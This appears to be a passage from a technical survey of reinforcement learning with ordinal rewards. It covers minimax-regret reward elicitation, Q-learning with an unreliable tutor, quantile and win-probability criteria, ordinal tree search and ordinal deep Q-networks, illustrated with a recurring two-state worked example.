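
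For given reward values, a policy's regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of that policy. Its maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward values that are still possible. The learner picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that maximum regret is δ, no other policy can be better by more than δ, whichever of the possible reward values are the true ones.

In the two-state example, where m can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the steady policy has a maximum regret of 1.6 (when m is 0) and the risky policy has a maximum regret of 0.4 (when m is 1). A learner that follows the risky policy with probability 0.8 and the steady one otherwise reduces the maximum regret to 0.32.

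To reduce the regret, the learner asks whether a particular reward is at least b, the midpoint of that reward's current bounds. Tutors find numbers difficult, but Regan and Boutilier point out that the question can be posed as a gamble. Asking whether m is at least 0.5 is the same as asking whether the tutor would rather have the middle reward for certain than an even chance of the best or the worst. If the tutor says yes, and then says that m is at least 0.75, the steady policy can lose at most 0.1. A designer who can accept that loss can stop there, without finding out whether m is above 0.8. Interactive value iteration gives no such bound on the loss if the tutor stops answering halfway.

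The learner also has to choose which reward to ask about. The most effective rule in the experiments favours rewards with wide bounds in states often visited by either the current policy or the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. On random problems with ten states and five actions, this rule brought the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which made the learner's policy provably optimal. The total width of the intervals between the bounds was then still 68% of its starting value. On a server problem with 900 combinations of state and action, the regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the combinations.

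A policy's maximum regret is much harder to compute, because the learner must search for the worst reward values and the best rival policy for those values at the same time. The rival's value multiplies unknown rewards by unknown visit counts, so the problem is no longer linear. The learner also can't solve it one step at a time, as in value iteration, because it would then assume different rewards for the same action at different steps and overstate the possible loss.

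Regan and Boutilier therefore alternate between two problems. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of reward values and rival policies. A second program finds the reward values and rival policy that give this policy the largest regret, and adds them to the list. The process stops when the second program finds no larger regret than the first did. The second program is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, Xu and Mannor showed that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

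The exact method is practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tried an approximation that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. On random problems, the error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%, and on the server problem each computation took less than three seconds. But the approximation may underestimate the regret and never overestimates it, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Interactive value iteration avoids computing minimax regret by asking the tutor whenever it cannot proceed, and needs only linear programs with one variable per reward level.

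Tutors can also give the learner other kinds of information. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018), a user corrects a minimax-regret learner by naming the action it should have taken and, optionally, the outcome the user had in mind. In the paper's example, a driver wants to take a longer road because it has a view of a canyon. If the driver tells a navigation device only to take that road, the device may leave it at the first opportunity. If the driver also tells it about the hoped-for view, the device can infer that the view is valuable and stay on the road until the driver has seen the canyon.

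### What a false answer does

Both methods treat every answer as certain. Suppose the tutor in the two-state example values the middle reward m at 0.9 but mistakenly picks the risky action in round 3. The learner concludes that m lies between 0.75 and 0.8 and never considers 0.9 again. All later comparisons favour the risky action, so the learner asks no more questions and settles on a policy worth 1.6 when one worth 1.8 was available.

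Minimax regret fails in the same way. If the same tutor wrongly denies that m is at least 0.5, the learner calculates a maximum regret of zero for the risky policy and stops. The true loss is 0.2, but the guarantee covers only reward values that the learner still considers possible.

Weng and colleagues warn that with an unreliable tutor the polytope may easily collapse. If one answer implies that m is at least 0.8 and another that it is at most 0.75, no value satisfies both, and the linear programs have no solution. A learner that asks only when both answers are still possible never reaches this point, because some values remain whichever answer it gets, but it also can't detect a mistake. Contradictions appear when the learner repeats a question as a check, combines answers from several people or accepts advice it didn't ask for, and the inequalities alone don't show which answer was wrong.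 Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work, while Weng and colleagues replaced the inequalities with probabilities, so that later answers can outweigh a false one.

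## Q-learning with ordinal rewards and an unreliable tutor

The 2013 workshop paper by Weng and colleagues allows for a tutor who errs and also drops the assumption that the learner knows the transition probabilities. The learner instead learns what its actions do by trying them in a simulator, as in ordinary Q-learning.

### Learning the counts by trial and error

In ordinary Q-learning, Q(s, a) is a number. Here it is the counting vector that the learner expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. All entries start at zero. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward with unit vector e and lands in state s′, it updates every entry of the vector:

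Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( e + γ · Q(s′, B(s′)) − Q(s, a) ).

This rule differs from the ordinary one only in using B(s′), the action that the learner currently considers best in s′, instead of maximizing over actions. A program can find the largest of five numbers without the tutor, but finding the best of five vectors may take several questions to the tutor. The learner therefore stores the best action for each state and changes it only when another action beats it in a comparison. The stored actions are initially random.

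After each update, the learner checks whether the stored action in s is still the best. If it just tried a different action, only that action's estimate has changed, so one comparison with the stored action is enough. If it took the stored action, that action's estimate may have fallen, so the learner compares it with all the others.

If we multiply each count by the true value of its reward and add the results, the vector update becomes the ordinary Q-learning update, provided that B(s′) is the best action in s′. The method can therefore do worse than ordinary Q-learning only when B stores a wrong action.

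Here is the start of a possible run on the two-state example, with a step size of 0.5 and the steady action stored at first. As before, the entries count worst, middle and best rewards.

| Step | State and action | Reward and next state | New estimate for that action | Stored action in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, steady | middle, 1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | steady |
| 2 | 1, risky | best, 1 | (0, 0.125, 0.5) | risky |
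| 3 | 1, risky | best, 2 | (0, 0.063, 0.75) | risky |
| 4 | 2, only action | worst, 1 | (0.5, 0.016, 0.188) | risky |
| 5 | 1, steady | middle, 1 | (0, 0.766, 0.188) | tutor decides |

Dominance settles the comparisons in the first three steps. After step 5 it no longer does, because the steady action has more rewards that are middle or better, while the risky action has more of the best ones. If the middle reward is worth m on a scale from 0 to 1, the steady action is better when m is above 0.8. So the learner asks the tutor whether 0.77 middle rewards and 0.19 best ones are better than 0.06 middle rewards and 0.75 best ones.

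The true counts for each action add up to 2, but the estimated counts add up to 0.95 and 0.81 because the learner has updated each estimate only twice. The tutor therefore has to compare two unfinished estimates, neither of which describes what its action leads to.

### Estimating the reward values

The learner records every answer. In each one, the tutor prefers a vector N to another vector N′. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that answer from the difference between the two vectors' utilities, Σ (Nₖ − N′ₖ)·uₖ, where uₖ is the unknown value of reward level k.

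The learner looks for the values uₖ that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole record, which are the values under which the tutor's answers were most likely. Two contradictory answers only pull the estimate in opposite directions, whereas they would leave the polytope method with no possible values.

To see how this works, suppose that the learner in the two-state example repeatedly asks about the counting vectors of the two policies, (0, 2, 0) and (0.4, 0, 1.6), and that it knows the tutor's precision to be c = 5. If m is truly 0.9, the steady policy leads by 0.2, and the tutor picks it about 73% of the time. If m is 0.5, the risky policy leads by 0.6, and the tutor picks that one about 95% of the time. The learner can reason backwards from these frequencies. If the tutor picks the steady policy in a fraction f of the answers, the best-fitting value is

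m = 0.8 + 0.1 · ln( f / (1 − f) ).

With 22 of 30 answers in favour of the steady policy, m = 0.90. The eight wrong answers help with this estimate because they show that the two policies are close. If the tutor had always picked the steady policy, the answers would show only that m is above 0.8.

The learner doesn't know the tutor's precision, c, and keeps it fixed at an assumed value, but a wrong assumption does little harm. Suppose c is 5 and the learner assumes 1. With enough varied questions, the best-fitting values come out near 0, 4.5 and 5 instead of 0, 0.9 and 1. The learner then divides them by the largest, which restores the original scale.

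### Deciding when to ask

An estimate based on a few unreliable answers may be far off, so the learner also needs to know how much to trust it. Weng and colleagues use the bootstrap for this. From a record of n answers, the learner draws n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It fits the values to this new sample and repeats the procedure many times. Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, for example, leaves an interval for the value of each reward level.

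When the learner compares two vectors, it calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that the tutor prefers the first one, given any values within the intervals. These bounds are easy to calculate because the probability rises with the value of every level that the first vector contains more of and falls with the values of the others. If both bounds are above one half, the learner picks the first vector without asking, and if both are below, it picks the second. Otherwise, it asks the tutor, records the answer and refits the values.

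In the two-state example, again with c = 5 and the two policies' counting vectors, the rule works as follows:

| Interval for m | Probability that the tutor prefers steady | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.01 to 0.27 | risky |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.12 to 0.62 | ask |
| 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.88 | ask |
| 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.87 | steady |

The learner asks the tutor if and only if the interval contains 0.8. The last two rows show the 95% bootstrap intervals when the tutor has picked the steady policy in 8 of 11 answers and in 22 of 30. So the learner may need a few dozen answers when m is 0.9, but eight can be enough when m is 0.5, even if one of them is wrong.

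If m is very close to 0.8, the learner may keep querying the tutor almost indefinitely about two policies of nearly equal value, where a mistake would lose almost nothing. This is because the rule depends on whether the order of two vectors is in doubt, and not on how much a mistake would lose. Regan and Boutilier's learner doesn't have this problem because it can stop once the largest possible loss is small enough.

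The rule also tends to overestimate the uncertainty when the scale has many levels, because it lets each level's value vary within its interval independently of the others. The tutor's answers may show clearly that level 7 is worth slightly more than level 6 while leaving both values uncertain. Separate intervals lose that information, so the learner asks again. It could avoid this by comparing the two vectors under each bootstrap fit and checking how often the same one ranks higher.

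A very short record causes the opposite problem. After a single answer, every bootstrap sample consists of that one answer, so all the fits are identical and the interval has zero width. The same happens after several answers that all agree. In the run above, the tutor's first question is hard because the estimates are still small. With c = 5 and m = 0.9, the tutor answers it correctly only 59% of the time. If the answer is wrong, the best-fitting value is m = 0 in every sample. The interval then contains only this false value and gives the learner no reason to ask again, which is the failure the method was meant to prevent.

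Requiring a minimum number of answers before the learner relies on its intervals would mostly solve this. The tutor in the experiments answered far more than one question, so the program presumably had a safeguard like this, but the paper doesn't describe one.

### What a wrong answer costs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the tutor errs most often when the options are close in value, which is also when an error does the least harm. The table shows this for the two policies, with c = 5. The last column multiplies the chance of a wrong answer by the value the learner loses by following it.

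| True value of m | Better policy | Lead | Tutor is right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | steady | 0.2 | 73% | 0.054 |
| 0.8 | equal | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | risky | 0.6 | 95% | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | risky | 1.2 | 99.8% | 0.003 |

The average loss is at most about 0.28/c for any lead. Here that is 0.056, which is small compared with policy values of 1.6 to 2. This bound assumes that the tutor's mistakes follow the S-shaped curve, but a tutor who misreads a question can err just as easily when the lead is large.

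The table is also slightly too favourable to the method, because the learner doesn't normally ask the tutor to compare whole policies. Q(s, a) describes taking action a once and then following the stored actions. If the risky action is stored in state 1 and the estimates have settled, the vector for the steady action is (0.2, 1, 0.8), because the learner goes back to taking risks after one steady step. With m at 0.9, the steady action's value is only 0.1 higher than the risky action's, and the tutor is right 62% of the time instead of 73%. But the loss from keeping the wrong action is still the full 0.2, because the learner repeats that action on every visit to state 1.

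So the chance of a mistake depends on the difference that a single step makes, and the tutor may easily miss a small difference that adds up to a large one when the learner keeps repeating the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.5, repetition can at most double the loss. With 0.95, which Weng and colleagues used in their experiments, it can multiply the loss by 20.

### Acting on the latest answer

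When the tutor answers a question, the learner immediately stores the winning action. It adds the answer to its record and refits the values, but doesn't check whether the new estimate agrees with the answer.

Suppose the tutor has preferred the steady policy in eight of ten answers and now picks the risky one. The record is now 8 of 11, which gives m = 0.90 and still favours the steady action, but the learner stores the risky one. The interval contains 0.8, so the next comparison in state 1 leads to another question, and the answer again determines which action is stored. As long as the learner is unsure, its choice depends only on the tutor's latest answer. Meanwhile, each update that ends in state 1 uses the risky action's counts, so the error spreads to the estimates for other actions and states.

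The learner would do better to treat the answer only as evidence, refit the values and store whichever action the new estimate favours. It could also recompute all its stored actions from the final estimate at the end of a run. Otherwise some states keep the tutor's last answer, even if it was wrong.

A simulation with a different kind of tutor suggests that following bad advice directly can be harmful. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), a simulated trainer recommended actions to a learner, and the experiments varied how often it gave advice and how consistent the advice was. Consistency affected the rewards collected much more than frequency did. When consistency was poor, more advice made the results slightly worse, and wrong advice often led the learner to fail the task. This trainer recommended actions instead of comparing rewards, so the size of the effect doesn't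 apply to the 2013 method.

Weng and colleagues don't prove that their algorithm converges, and they have no counterpart to Weng and Zanuttini's polynomial bound on the number of questions for a reliable tutor. Part of a proof would be straightforward, because ordinary Q-learning converges if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size suitably, and the vector version behaves the same way once all the stored actions are right and stay right. Showing that they become right would be difficult. The algorithm as printed doesn't guarantee this, since a few false answers that agree can stop the questions permanently.

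### The experiments

Weng and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated decision processes with 100 to 500 states and five actions. Each action could lead to seven next states in the smallest problems and nine in the largest. The hidden reward values were random whole numbers between 0 and 99, and the discount factor was 0.95. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

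They first measured how often the learner had to consult the tutor. With 100 states and 5 to 25 reward levels, the tutor decided between about 8% and 20% of the comparisons, and the fitted model decided the rest. The tutor's share rose with the number of levels. With 20 levels and 100 to 500 states, its share was between about 10% and 16% and rose slightly with the number of states. The number of levels matters more, which makes sense because each new level is another value to estimate.

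The paper doesn't report how many questions these shares amount to. The algorithm makes at least one comparison at every step. If all of them count toward the shares, a run includes at least 100,000 comparisons, and 8% of them is at least 8,000 questions. With five actions, the learner makes four comparisons whenever it takes the stored action, so the number could be several times higher. It could also be lower if dominance settled many comparisons without the model or the tutor.

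Even so, the total is probably far more than a person would tolerate. For comparison, *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* reports about 80 questions for the original planning method, with its error-free tutor, on random problems with 100 states and ten levels. Some of the extra questions are needed to cope with errors, but others come from asking about unfinished estimates and nearly equal actions.

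The other experiment tested whether relying on the fitted model makes the result worse. Weng and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version that sends every comparison to the tutor. For each state they took the difference between the two estimated values, averaged it over all states and expressed it as a percentage of the largest single reward. This difference was below 1% on average for every number of states. With a discount factor of 0.95, a state's value can be up to 20 times the largest reward, so a difference of 1% of that reward is only 0.05% of the largest possible value.

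The paper doesn't report the precision, c, of its simulated tutor, so it is unclear how unreliable the tutor was and how much the results show about learning from unreliable tutors. The tutor's error rate could be anywhere from negligible to close to chance, depending on c and the scale of the values it compares. The values in these problems can reach nearly 2,000. Suppose one action leads another by 20 points, about 1% of that. If a tutor with c = 1 judges the raw values, a wrong answer is practically impossible. If the rewards are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lead shrinks to 0.2, and the same tutor is right only 55% of the time. Weng and colleagues also didn't vary the error rate, so the experiments cannot show how the results change as the tutor gets worse.

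The comparison with the always-asking version raises a similar doubt. Weng and colleagues describe that version as equivalent to standard Q-learning with the true rewards, but this holds only if the tutor never errs. A learner that always asks an unreliable tutor never averages the answers. In the two-state example, with m = 0.9 and c = 5, it would get the wrong action from more than a third of its questions once the estimates had settled. Weng and colleagues don't say whether the tutor in the baseline made mistakes. If it did, matching the baseline is a weak result, because a learner that pools thousands of answers ought to do better. The result is much stronger if the baseline's tutor was error-free and the pooling learner's tutor was not.

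The measure of loss has its own problems. It compares the values that the learners estimated, without running either learner's policy to see what it would earn. For the 2013 method, the formula also uses the best action in each state under the true reward values, even if the learner has stored a different one. Suppose the learner has wrongly settled on the risky action in the two-state example with m = 0.9. Its policy is worth 1.6 in state 1, and the best policy is worth 1.8. The formula gives 1.7 because it includes one steady step that the learner would not take, so it understates the loss in state 1 by half.

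(The formula as printed also subtracts the baseline's value from the method's, so a positive "loss" would mean that the method had the higher value.)

The 100,000 steps may also have been too few. A problem with 500 states and five actions has 2,500 estimates to learn, so each gets 40 updates on average. Because the estimates depend on rewards dozens of steps ahead, many may still have been far from their final values. Two learners that start from zero and stop early can agree closely even if neither has found a good policy.

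The experiments make it plausible that a fitted model can replace most of the tutor's answers without changing the estimates much, which would ease the method's main burden, questioning the tutor. But the experiments provide hardly any evidence that the method copes with a tutor who makes many mistakes. No human took part, so they also don't show whether people could answer such questions. Weng and colleagues call their results preliminary. They planned to test the algorithm on more realistic problems and to look for better ways of choosing questions.

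A more convincing test, which would take little extra work, would run the learned policies and score them with the true rewards for several known values of c. It would compare these scores with those of ordinary Q-learning trained on the true rewards and those of a learner that always follows the same unreliable tutor.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published such a test, a replication of the 2013 experiments, or a trial of the algorithm with human tutors. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* lists the algorithm as the Q-learning counterpart of interactive value iteration but adds no experiments. It suggests that a learner could ask fewer questions by computing a small set of policies that approximates every undominated policy, then asking the tutor only about those. Alizadeh and colleagues had already built a similar planning method, but for a tutor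 who makes no mistakes.

The most similar later algorithm, from *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019), has no tutor. It uses almost the same vector update, both in a table and in a neural network that predicts the counts for states it has not seen before. It chooses between actions by comparing the counts directly, so it never estimates numeric values for the rewards. Zap and colleagues compared it with standard algorithms that use numeric rewards, but not with methods that use additional human feedback, because they didn't intend it as a substitute for those methods.

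## Choosing actions from ordinal rewards without assigning numbers

Estimating reward values from a tutor's answers takes many questions, and the estimates may still be wrong. Other methods choose actions using only the order of the rewards and how often each one occurs. Stochastic dominance also uses only this information, but it leaves many pairs of policies unranked, so these methods need a stronger rule, such as comparing medians or choosing the policy that more often earns the better reward.

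### Quantiles of the rewards received

To compare policies by quantiles, Weng divides each counting vector by its total, which gives the share of each reward. In the two-state example, the steady policy receives only middle rewards, while the risky policy's rewards are 20% worst and 80% best. The τ-quantile is the reward level a fraction τ of the way through a policy's rewards when they are sorted from worst to best. The median is the 0.5-quantile.

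The steady policy's median is the middle reward and the risky policy's is the best reward, so comparing medians favours the risky policy. Comparing tenth percentiles favours the steady policy, because the risky policy's tenth percentile is the worst reward. The choice changes at τ = 0.2. At exactly that point, the risky policy's quantile could be either the worst or the best reward, so the designer has to choose between the pessimistic and the optimistic value.

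So the designer has to choose τ instead of a value for the middle reward. That choice may be easier to justify, since τ specifies how often bad steps are tolerable. With τ = 0.05, for example, the learner maximizes the level that it reaches or exceeds 95% of the time.

The drawback is that a quantile leaves out almost everything else about the policy. A policy that gets the best reward 51% of the time and the worst 49% of the time has the same median as one that gets the best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. Weng suggests breaking ties by the share of rewards above the quantile, but that doesn't help here because no reward is above the best one.

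Weng uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest quantile. The unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the learner takes each action in each state. The transition probabilities impose linear constraints on these numbers, and every solution corresponds to a policy. For each level j, starting from the lowest, a linear program finds the smallest possible count of rewards at level j or below. The process stops at the first level where this minimum is at least τ times the total count. That level is the best achievable quantile, and the policy from the program for the level below achieves it.

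In the two-state example, the total count is 2, so the target for the median is 1. The learner can reduce the count of worst rewards to 0 with the steady policy, and the combined count of worst and middle rewards to 0.4 with the risky policy. Both counts are below 1, so the highest median the learner can achieve is the best reward, which the risky policy gives.

Weng proves that, for a given starting state, some policy that always takes the same action in each state is optimal. But the optimal policy can depend on the starting state, which never happens with numeric rewards. The 55th percentile shows this in the two-state example:

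| Starting state | Rewards of steady policy | Rewards of risky policy | Better at the 55th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% middle | 20% worst, 80% best | risky |
| 2 | 50% worst, 50% middle | 60% worst, 40% best | steady |

A learner that starts in state 2 should therefore plan to be steady. But if it recalculates one step later, in state 1, it should take risks. It has to either stick to its original plan or accept that its plans keep changing. It also can't use value iteration, because the best plan for one state may not contain the best plans for the states that follow.

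### Quantiles of whole histories

Weng's quantile describes individual rewards, so it can't distinguish a policy that gives every patient one bad month from one that gives a few patients many bad months. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, take the quantile over whole histories instead. They point out that service companies usually want to satisfy nearly all customers, rather than satisfy customers on average, and that Amazon manages its cloud services by the 99.9% quantile.

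This requires a ranking of histories, which a scale of rewards doesn't provide. In the two-state example, somebody has to decide whether the best reward followed by the worst is better than two middle rewards. Without discounting, that is the same as deciding whether the middle reward's value is less than halfway between the worst and the best.

Given such a ranking, the algorithm is a binary search:

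1. Choose a target history in the middle of the range that is still possible.
2. Find the policy with the highest probability of doing better than the target.
3. If this probability is more than 1 − τ, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.

If histories fall into a thousand grades, ten rounds are enough. Step 2 is an ordinary planning problem in which a history is worth 1 if it beats the target and 0 otherwise. The learner solves it backwards from the last step, for every state and every possible record so far. The policy must depend on that record, because a learner that has already secured its target should act differently from one that is behind.

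Gilbert and his co-authors tested the running time on random problems and on a data centre, where the learner decides at each step how many servers to keep on. The data-centre problem has 2,700 states with 30 servers, and its running times were much more reasonable than those of the random problems. However, all the rewards were numeric, and the data-centre reward was an existing formula that adds up service quality and power use. The experiment shows that the method is practical at this size, but not that the resulting policy runs a data centre better or that ranking histories is easier than writing the formula.

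### The probability of winning

Another approach compares actions directly. Draw one reward at random from action a's distribution and one from action b's. If pₖ(a) is the share of level k among a's rewards, the probability that a wins, with ties counted as half, is

P(a beats b) = Σₖ pₖ(a) · ( share of b's rewards below level k + ½ · pₖ(b) ).

With more than two actions, action a's score is its average probability of beating each of the others. This is called the Borda score, after a voting method.

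In the two-state example, the risky policy beats the steady one with probability 0.8, because 80% of its rewards are the best one and the steady policy always earns the middle one. This probability doesn't depend on the middle reward's value, m. Even if m is 0.9, which makes the steady policy better, the risky policy still wins four draws out of five, because the rule ignores how much the two rewards differ in each draw.

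Let p be the share of best rewards in a policy whose other rewards are all worst. With numeric rewards, this policy is better than the steady one if p is greater than m, but by the probability of winning, it is better if p is greater than 0.5. So against the steady policy, the rule treats the middle reward as worth exactly 0.5, whatever m is. If m is close to 1 and p is just above 0.5, the learner chooses this policy and loses almost half the value the steady one would have given.

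The value that the rule implicitly gives a reward also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose we add seven policies to the example that always earn the worst reward. The steady policy always beats them, while the risky policy scores 0.9 against them, because a fifth of its draws are ties and a tie counts as half a win. The average scores are now 0.90 for the steady policy and 0.89 for the risky one, so the learner switches to the steady policy even though neither policy's rewards have changed. Quantiles don't have this problem, because each policy's quantile depends only on its own rewards.

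### Ordinal tree search

*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) uses the Borda score in a planning method for games. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible continuations of a game and stores the results in a tree. At each position in the tree, it chooses the action with the highest sum of the average result so far and a bonus for rarely tried actions. It then plays random moves to the end of the game or a depth limit, and updates the averages along the path.

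The ordinal version stores how often each result followed each action, and uses the Borda score in place of the average:

score of a = B(a) + 2C · √( 2 ln n / n(a) ),

where n is the number of simulations through the position, n(a) is the number that chose a, and C controls how much the search explores.

Joppen and Fürnkranz wanted to fix what other researchers had called cowardly behaviour. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually makes progress but sometimes kills the player. A few deaths can pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still, so an ordinary search chooses to stand still. The ordinal search chooses to jump if jumping gives the better result more often than standing still does.

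The ordinal search can also be more cautious than averaging. In another of their examples, action a has the results 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b has 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Action a has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the ordinal search chooses b because b wins two thirds of the comparisons. The search gives no extra weight to a rare result for being extremely good or bad.

They compared the two searches on seven video games, with four limits on the number of simulated moves. For every game and limit, they ran each method 40 times with each of 36 settings and reported the best setting. The ordinal search had an average rank of 1.9 among six methods, compared with 3.1 for ordinary tree search and 3 for YOLOBOT, a program that had won several competitions. The ordinal search's lead over all the other tree searches was statistically significant.

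Most of this lead comes from points rather than wins. The ordinal search won more games than the ordinary one in seven of the 28 comparisons and fewer in six. In the other 15, both won equally often, and the ordinal search scored more points every time. In *Whackamole*, for example, both won every game at the highest limit, but the ordinal search averaged 72.5 points and the ordinary one 44.4.

The numbers that the ordinary search received may explain part of the difference. Joppen and Fürnkranz mapped lost games to the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1, unfinished games to the middle third and won games to the highest third, and used the game's points to set the position within each third. As a result, one extra point hardly changed the average. They acknowledge that another mapping would probably have worked better, and argue that the advantage of their method is not having to look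 for one. A variant that rescaled the results at each position did no better than the ordinary search, so scale doesn't explain the whole difference. The limits also counted simulated moves rather than time, which helped the ordinal search because updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average.

### Noise and bucketing

Storing every distinct result takes a lot of memory when rewards are noisy, because almost every result is then new. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz, 2019) groups the results into buckets of about equal size. The number of buckets grows with the logarithm of the number of results, so the search keeps a detailed record only for actions it tries often. When a new bucket becomes available, the algorithm splits the fullest one at the median of the last three results added to that bucket.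 It can't use the midpoint between the bucket's bounds, because an ordinal scale has no midpoints.

They added random noise to the scores in three of the games. With a standard deviation of 10, ordinary tree search won almost no games, while the ordinal versions mostly kept winning, but with fewer points. In *Jaws*, the ordinal versions still won between 60% and 90% of games. Bucketing made no significant difference to wins, points or speed, probably because the search rarely collected enough results for the savings to matter.

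The ordinal search resists noise impressively, but some of this resistance may again come from scale. The exploration bonus in ordinary tree search suits rewards between 0 and 1, and noise this large outweighs it. The ordinal search uses winning probabilities, which always stay within that range. A fairer test would rescale the bonus to match the noise.

### Ordinal Q-learning and deep Q-networks

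Zap and colleagues applied the same score to Q-learning. Their learner divides each counting vector by its total and chooses the action with the highest average probability of winning. An ordinary deep Q-network uses a neural network instead of a table and outputs one estimated value for each action. The ordinal version has a separate network for each action, with one output for each reward level.

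They tested both versions on two standard control tasks: CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-part arm. They compared each version with the same algorithm trained on the tasks' numeric rewards and on altered rewards meant to represent careless design.

| Method and task | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, CartPole | ordinal best | ordinal reaches the top score of 200 sooner |
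| Q-learning, Acrobot | original rewards best, ordinal level with altered | ordinal level with original (about 30% wins), altered clearly worse |
| Deep network, CartPole | ordinal and original near 150, altered below 100 | all similar |
| Deep network, Acrobot | original rewards best | ordinal and original near 100% wins, altered 60% |

Short training lasted 400 episodes for Q-learning and 160 for the networks, and long training lasted 10,000 and 1,000. Dropping numeric rewards did little harm on these tasks after long training. The main drawback was computing time, which roughly doubled for Q-learning on CartPole and for the networks on Acrobot.

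The comparison with altered rewards is less convincing. Zap and colleagues subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100, which changes the scale and the position of zero but not the relative spacing. The comparison therefore doesn't test the problem in the two-state example, where the designer gets the order right and the spacing wrong. It shows that the standard algorithms are sensitive to scale and to the choice of zero, which a designer can often fix by rescaling.

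Dividing by the total also causes a problem when episodes can end. In the version of the two-state example with a stopping action, stopping has the counting vector (0, 1, 0) and the steady policy has (0, 2, 0). After division, both vectors become (0, 1, 0), so the learner cannot rank continuing above stopping, even if the middle reward is very good.

### Invented numbers and ignored sizes

Joppen and Fürnkranz argue that any numbers assigned to ordinal rewards are arbitrary and will bias the learner. Joppen and colleagues note that in their games, with few exceptions, collecting a diamond, killing an enemy or finding a key each adds exactly one point, which is unlikely to reflect how much each brings the player closer to winning. A designer who treats these points as amounts is relying on information the points don't contain.

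But a rule that ignores sizes is biased too. Joppen and Fürnkranz concede that the Borda method "induces a fixed bias" and that their example of a cowardly search can be reversed so that the average gives the right answer. The bias is also harder to see than a number in a reward table, and it can shift when somebody adds an action, as in the example of the seven useless policies.

In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, an extended version of the tree-search paper, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) observe that an ordinal learner, which ignores how much better one outcome is than another, would choose a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% over no treatment. They therefore added a hierarchical version that first compares treatments only on deaths and uses a statistical test to discard those that are significantly worse. It then compares the remaining treatments on the full scale.

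A simulation compared learners on 500 patients with four options. One treatment killed 20% of patients and fully cured the other 80%, the same distribution as the risky policy's rewards. Another killed 80% and cured 20%. A mild treatment always gave a wellbeing of 0.7, and no treatment gave 0.6. When each learner used the exploration setting that gave it the highest average wellbeing, the plain ordinal learner caused about 84 deaths and a standard numeric learner about 80. The hierarchical learner caused as few as 2.4 on average, but wellbeing was about 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the other two.

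The hierarchical learner did well because it was given the extra information that death is far worse than any other outcome. The numeric learner was given a reward of 0 for a death. With a reward of −1, the deadly treatment would have averaged 0.6, and the mild one would have scored higher. Joppen and Fürnkranz are right that any finite number still allows some deaths in exchange for enough cures. But their rule also has a hidden trade-off, since whether a difference in deaths is significant depends on the number of patients so far.

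Ignoring the sizes of rewards makes sense when nobody knows anything about them, which is less common than it sounds. A doctor who can't put a number on death still knows that it is much worse than nausea. In the two-state example, knowing only that the middle reward is worth more than 0.8 is enough to choose the steady policy. Methods that keep a range of possible reward values can use that knowledge, but maximizing the median or the probability of winning doesn't.

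### Cycles among winners

The probability of winning can also go round in circles. In Weng's example with a five-level scale, policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda score and the median both produce a ranking anyway, but they don't agree on it:

| Policy | Rewards | Median | Borda score | Share in the balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% second-best, 49% worst | second-best | 0.39 | 4% |
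| B | always third-best | third-best | 0.50 | 92% |
| C | 49% best, 51% fourth-best | fourth-best | 0.61 | 4% |

The median selects A and the Borda score selects C. The last column comes from another approach, which keeps the cycle and looks for a mixture of policies that no single policy beats more than half the time. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on learning from preferences, calls such a mixture a minimax winner and traces the idea to social choice theory. The minimax winner is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the one with the better reward wins. Here the mixture is almost entirely B. These three reasonable rules favour different policies even though they use the same ranks and frequencies.

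Skew-symmetric bilinear utilities, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s, provide a general theory for this. Ordinary utility gives each outcome a number. Fishburn's theory gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, which measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). Policy p is at least as good as policy q if

Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y) ≥ 0,

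where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes and p(x) is the probability of x under policy p. If φ(x, y) is the difference between two ordinary utilities, this is the usual comparison of expected values. If φ is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, it is the probability of winning. Between these extremes, φ can make a narrow win count for less than a crushing defeat, so the theory doesn't force anyone to ignore sizes. But somebody then has to supply a number for every pair of outcomes, which is more work than supplying one for each outcome.

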